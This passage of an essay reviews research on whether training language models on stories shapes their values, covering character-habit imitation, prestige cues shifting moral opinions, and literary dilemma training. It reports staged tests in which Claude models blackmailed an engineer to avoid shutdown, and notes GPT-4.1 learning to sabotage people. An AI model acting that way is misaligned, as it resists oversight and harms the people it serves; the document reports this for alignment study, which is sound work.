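It would be alarming if a model copied all of fiction's many bad examples equally, so the researchers tested which characters influence it most. They trained a chatbot on a mix of two kinds of story. In one, a helpful character starts talking about bees when told not to do something, and in the other, a dismissive character talks about crows in the same situation. The researchers then counted how often the chatbot brought up each animal when a user told it not to do something. They repeated the experiment with the animals swapped, in case bees are easier to learn, and used otters and octopuses to compare characters from different universities.

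| Characters in the two sets of stories | Chatbot shows the first character's habit | Chatbot shows the second character's habit |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful adviser / dismissive adviser | about 50% | about 10% |
| Polite adviser / polite person seeking advice | about 30% | about 20% |
| Adviser from an elite university / adviser from a less famous one | 49.6% | 21.7% |

The chatbot mostly copied the characters who were most like a chatbot in manner. In preliminary experiments, stories about AI characters had no significantly greater influence than stories about people, so a similar manner seems to matter more than being an AI. By contrast, the children who heard about the raccoon seemed to need human characters for a story to influence them.

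The comparison between universities has the best control. The researchers left a blank for the university in every story and filled it in at the end, so that "Yale" or "Wichita State" on a sweatshirt was the only difference. (The sweatshirts and mugs come up several times per story, which few novelists would risk.)

They used the same device to change moral opinions. In these stories, one character argues for prioritising either the protection of future generations or help for people alive today. When the characters from elite universities argued for future generations, GPT-4.1 later favoured them in 54.8 per cent of its answers to open questions, compared with 21.1 per cent when those characters argued for people alive today. When the universities were assigned at random, the figure was 27.5 per cent, close to the original model's 25.2 per cent.

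A test with pairs of invented charities gave a less clear result. The original model chose the future-focused charity 16 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the model trained with random universities. Training on the debate had a large effect in this test regardless of who wore the sweatshirt.

These datasets contained only stories. When the researchers mixed the stories with text like that used in pretraining, the tendency to copy similar characters weakened considerably in the one base model (a model that has only been through pretraining) they tried. A few thousand stories among hundreds of billions of words might have much less influence.

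### Stories about a well-behaved AI

Companies have already begun to use stories in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct a fault in its Claude models that had appeared in staged tests. When a model discovered that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair, it sometimes blackmailed him.

Just after pretraining, before the models became assistants, researchers gave them clearly fictional stories about an AI that behaves as Claude's constitution recommends. The constitution is Anthropic's long description of how Claude should think and act. The stories weren't about blackmail, but 14 million tokens of them significantly reduced misconduct in the tests.

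In a larger experiment, Kutasov and colleagues combined documents discussing the constitution with about 12,000 stories. Many of the stories are about ordinary difficult conversations, and the narrator describes how the AI handles criticism or sets a boundary. Adding the stories reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. The best combination reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. These stories centre on the AI and the narrator explains its reasons, which may be why they had more effect than the rewritten novels that Tice's team used. Kutasov's team aren't sure what makes the stories work, and acknowledge that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work.

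*Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), by Chloe Li and colleagues, belongs to the same line of research. *Story Imprinting* describes Li's team as training models on synthetic documents that discuss a model spec, a developer's statement of how its model should behave. According to the subtitle of Li's paper, this improves how later training generalises. Since the documents discuss principles openly, as a textbook does, any improvement would be better evidence about exposition than about fiction.

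Anthropic's most striking result also came from something other than stories. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resists a temptation like the one in the tests only reduced misconduct from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The difference resembles Aristotle's distinction between giving a student "the that" and adding "the because". The team got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a *user* has a moral problem and the assistant gives careful advice. This suggests the model had learned more than what to do in one kind of scene, although all these figures come from a few staged scenarios and from a company testing its own models.

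### Dilemmas from four novels

The studies discussed so far used stories that machines wrote for training. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) used classic literature to find out whether a model that learns to argue well about moral dilemmas also learns to judge well.

1. A large model searched *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* for dilemmas, and found 185.
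2. A logic program checked that a person could fulfil either of the two duties in each dilemma but not both. 156 passed.
3. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of a particular ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's. It did this for five theories.
4. The same small model compared the arguments two at a time and picked the better one.
5. Training then made arguments like the winners more likely.

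This procedure doesn't reward correct verdicts. The logic program can show that two duties conflict, but it can't represent one as weightier, so only the model's own preferences among arguments settle whether saving a life matters more than keeping a promise.

The model became more decisive. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, it changed its verdict on 14.3 per cent of difficult cases before training and 6.6 per cent afterwards. It also hedged much less when people asked it for advice. Its arguments used "must" and "should" more often, and "because" and "though" less often.

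Its judgment didn't improve to match. When it heard the same quarrel from each side, it sided with both tellers about as often as before. On a test of 709 fables, in which it had to pick the right moral from five, its score fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent. The drop is small. The test accepts only one moral per fable, even if another is reasonable, but the original model was scored against the same answers, so this doesn't explain the drop.

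To see what the novels had contributed, the researchers trained another copy on synthetic dilemmas with no literary source. Its verdicts were about as steady as those of the copy trained on the novels. It also showed 69 per cent of the same changes in style, typically about nine tenths as strong. The researchers attribute only one difference to literature, which is that the copy trained on the novels hedged 5.6 percentage points less. They trained each copy only once, so even this could be partly luck. The change in style evidently came from rewarding a certain kind of argument, and the novels contributed very little to it.

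This is a good reason not to credit great books whenever a model changes after training on something extracted from them, but a much weaker reason to think that novels have nothing to teach. The small model was trained on dilemmas, each made up of a situation and two duties, and not on the novels themselves. Twenty-five of the dilemmas came from *Crime and Punishment*, but they leave out the pages in which Raskolnikov gives Sonya one explanation after another. They also leave out the contrasts between characters that Carroll thinks readers learn from and the tact that Nussbaum thinks they practise. The synthetic dilemmas may also owe something to literature, because the model that wrote them had presumably been pretrained on a great many novels. A fairer test would compare whole chapters with summaries of the same events, and reward interpretations that hold up when the story continues.

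### Clarified, acquired or shifted?

A reminder can show whether a learner already had an ability, as the proposed test for readers of *The Golden Bowl* was meant to do. With a language model, the reminder can be a prompt. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave the original small model a prompt with four worked examples and no training. It then changed its verdict in only 2.1 per cent of the difficult cases, fewer than the trained model did, and almost never hedged. Randomly chosen examples also reduced the figure, but only to 4.3 per cent. So the model could be decisive before it was trained, and training is best described as shifting it towards a manner it already had.

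Shifting should also leave the old pattern in place, so it can return when the setting changes. *Story Imprinting* reports something like this. When the researchers gave the fine-tuned chatbot standing instructions to be dismissive, it switched from talking about bees to talking about crows. It had learned both habits, and the character it was playing determined which one appeared.

Kutasov and colleagues think their stories worked by causing a shift. They think that a model in a situation its safety training didn't cover falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story, and that much of this came from science fiction. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on documents about the constitution, models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you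 think?". A person who had absorbed a moral lesson wouldn't normally answer differently when asked about herself by name. A shift doesn't require training. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Bad company corrupts good morals* that long negative narratives in a prompt made several models less accurate on moral questions.

But shifting can't explain everything. According to the persona selection model, which Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026, pretraining teaches a network to simulate a huge cast of characters, and later training selects one of them as the assistant. As *Story Imprinting* points out, that cast is unlikely to have included a polite adviser who talks about bees whenever someone tells him not to do something. Only a reminder that stated the rule would have brought this habit out of the original model. The stories supplied this new habit and attached it to a type of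 character the model could already play.

The habit of retaliating is in between. Pretraining must have included many tales of people who smile at an insult and take revenge later. The stories added a connection between this familiar behaviour and a helpful adviser. Carroll says stories connect old material, but he couldn't call this clarification, just as he couldn't with *Triumph of the Will*, because a rude parent doesn't deserve to have his baby poisoned.

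This suggests a way to tell clarifying from shifting. Researchers could choose a principle that a model already defends in many roles, and train one copy of the model on stories whose lesson follows from it. A second copy would get equally vivid stories, with equally likeable characters, whose lesson contradicts it. If the stories clarify, the first copy should adopt its lesson much more easily than the second and be able to extend it to cases unlike the stories. If they shift, both copies should adopt their lessons, provided the characters resemble the assistant.

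Nobody has run exactly this experiment, but the existing results look more like a model's values shifting than being clarified. GPT-4.1 learned to sabotage people although its makers had trained it to help them. Its opinion about future generations also depended on which university's sweatshirt a speaker wore. A model that was working out what followed from its own principles would have had no reason to change its opinion based on where the speaker had studied. The researchers doubt that it was deferring to prestige, because earlier work found that a source's credibility made little difference to what models came to believe. They suspect that the model represents the assistant as the sort of person who went to Yale.

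The best candidate for clarification is Claude after its training on advice. By default, a model that resorted to blackmail would often remark that its actions could count as blackmail, and then put its goal first. It already had the concept and could apply it correctly. After training on conversations about other people's dilemmas, it reasoned that threatening the engineer would be manipulative and that a good goal didn't justify it. It looks as if the model came to see the force of a principle it already knew, but it might instead have shifted to a more scrupulous character who talks this way. Checking whether its verdict stays the same when its role changes, as suggested for Tice's models, would help to tell the two apart. Even if the verdict did stay the same, the clarification would have come from advice, not fiction.

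Showing that a model had acquired a *moral* concept from stories would require a different kind of evidence. Suppose researchers invented a wrong that has no name in English, such as helping someone in a way that prevents them from ever returning the favour, and wrote a thousand stories about villagers who recognise and resent it, without any character defining it. A second model would be trained on control stories in which the villagers resent acts at random. If only the model trained on the coherent stories could pick out new cases, and the original model couldn't do so even when told to look for subtle unkindness, the concept would have come from the stories. The model might still have learned only what annoys these villagers. If it could also explain what their rule protects and identify a case in which they had applied it unfairly, there would be a good argument that it had learned something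 about right and wrong.
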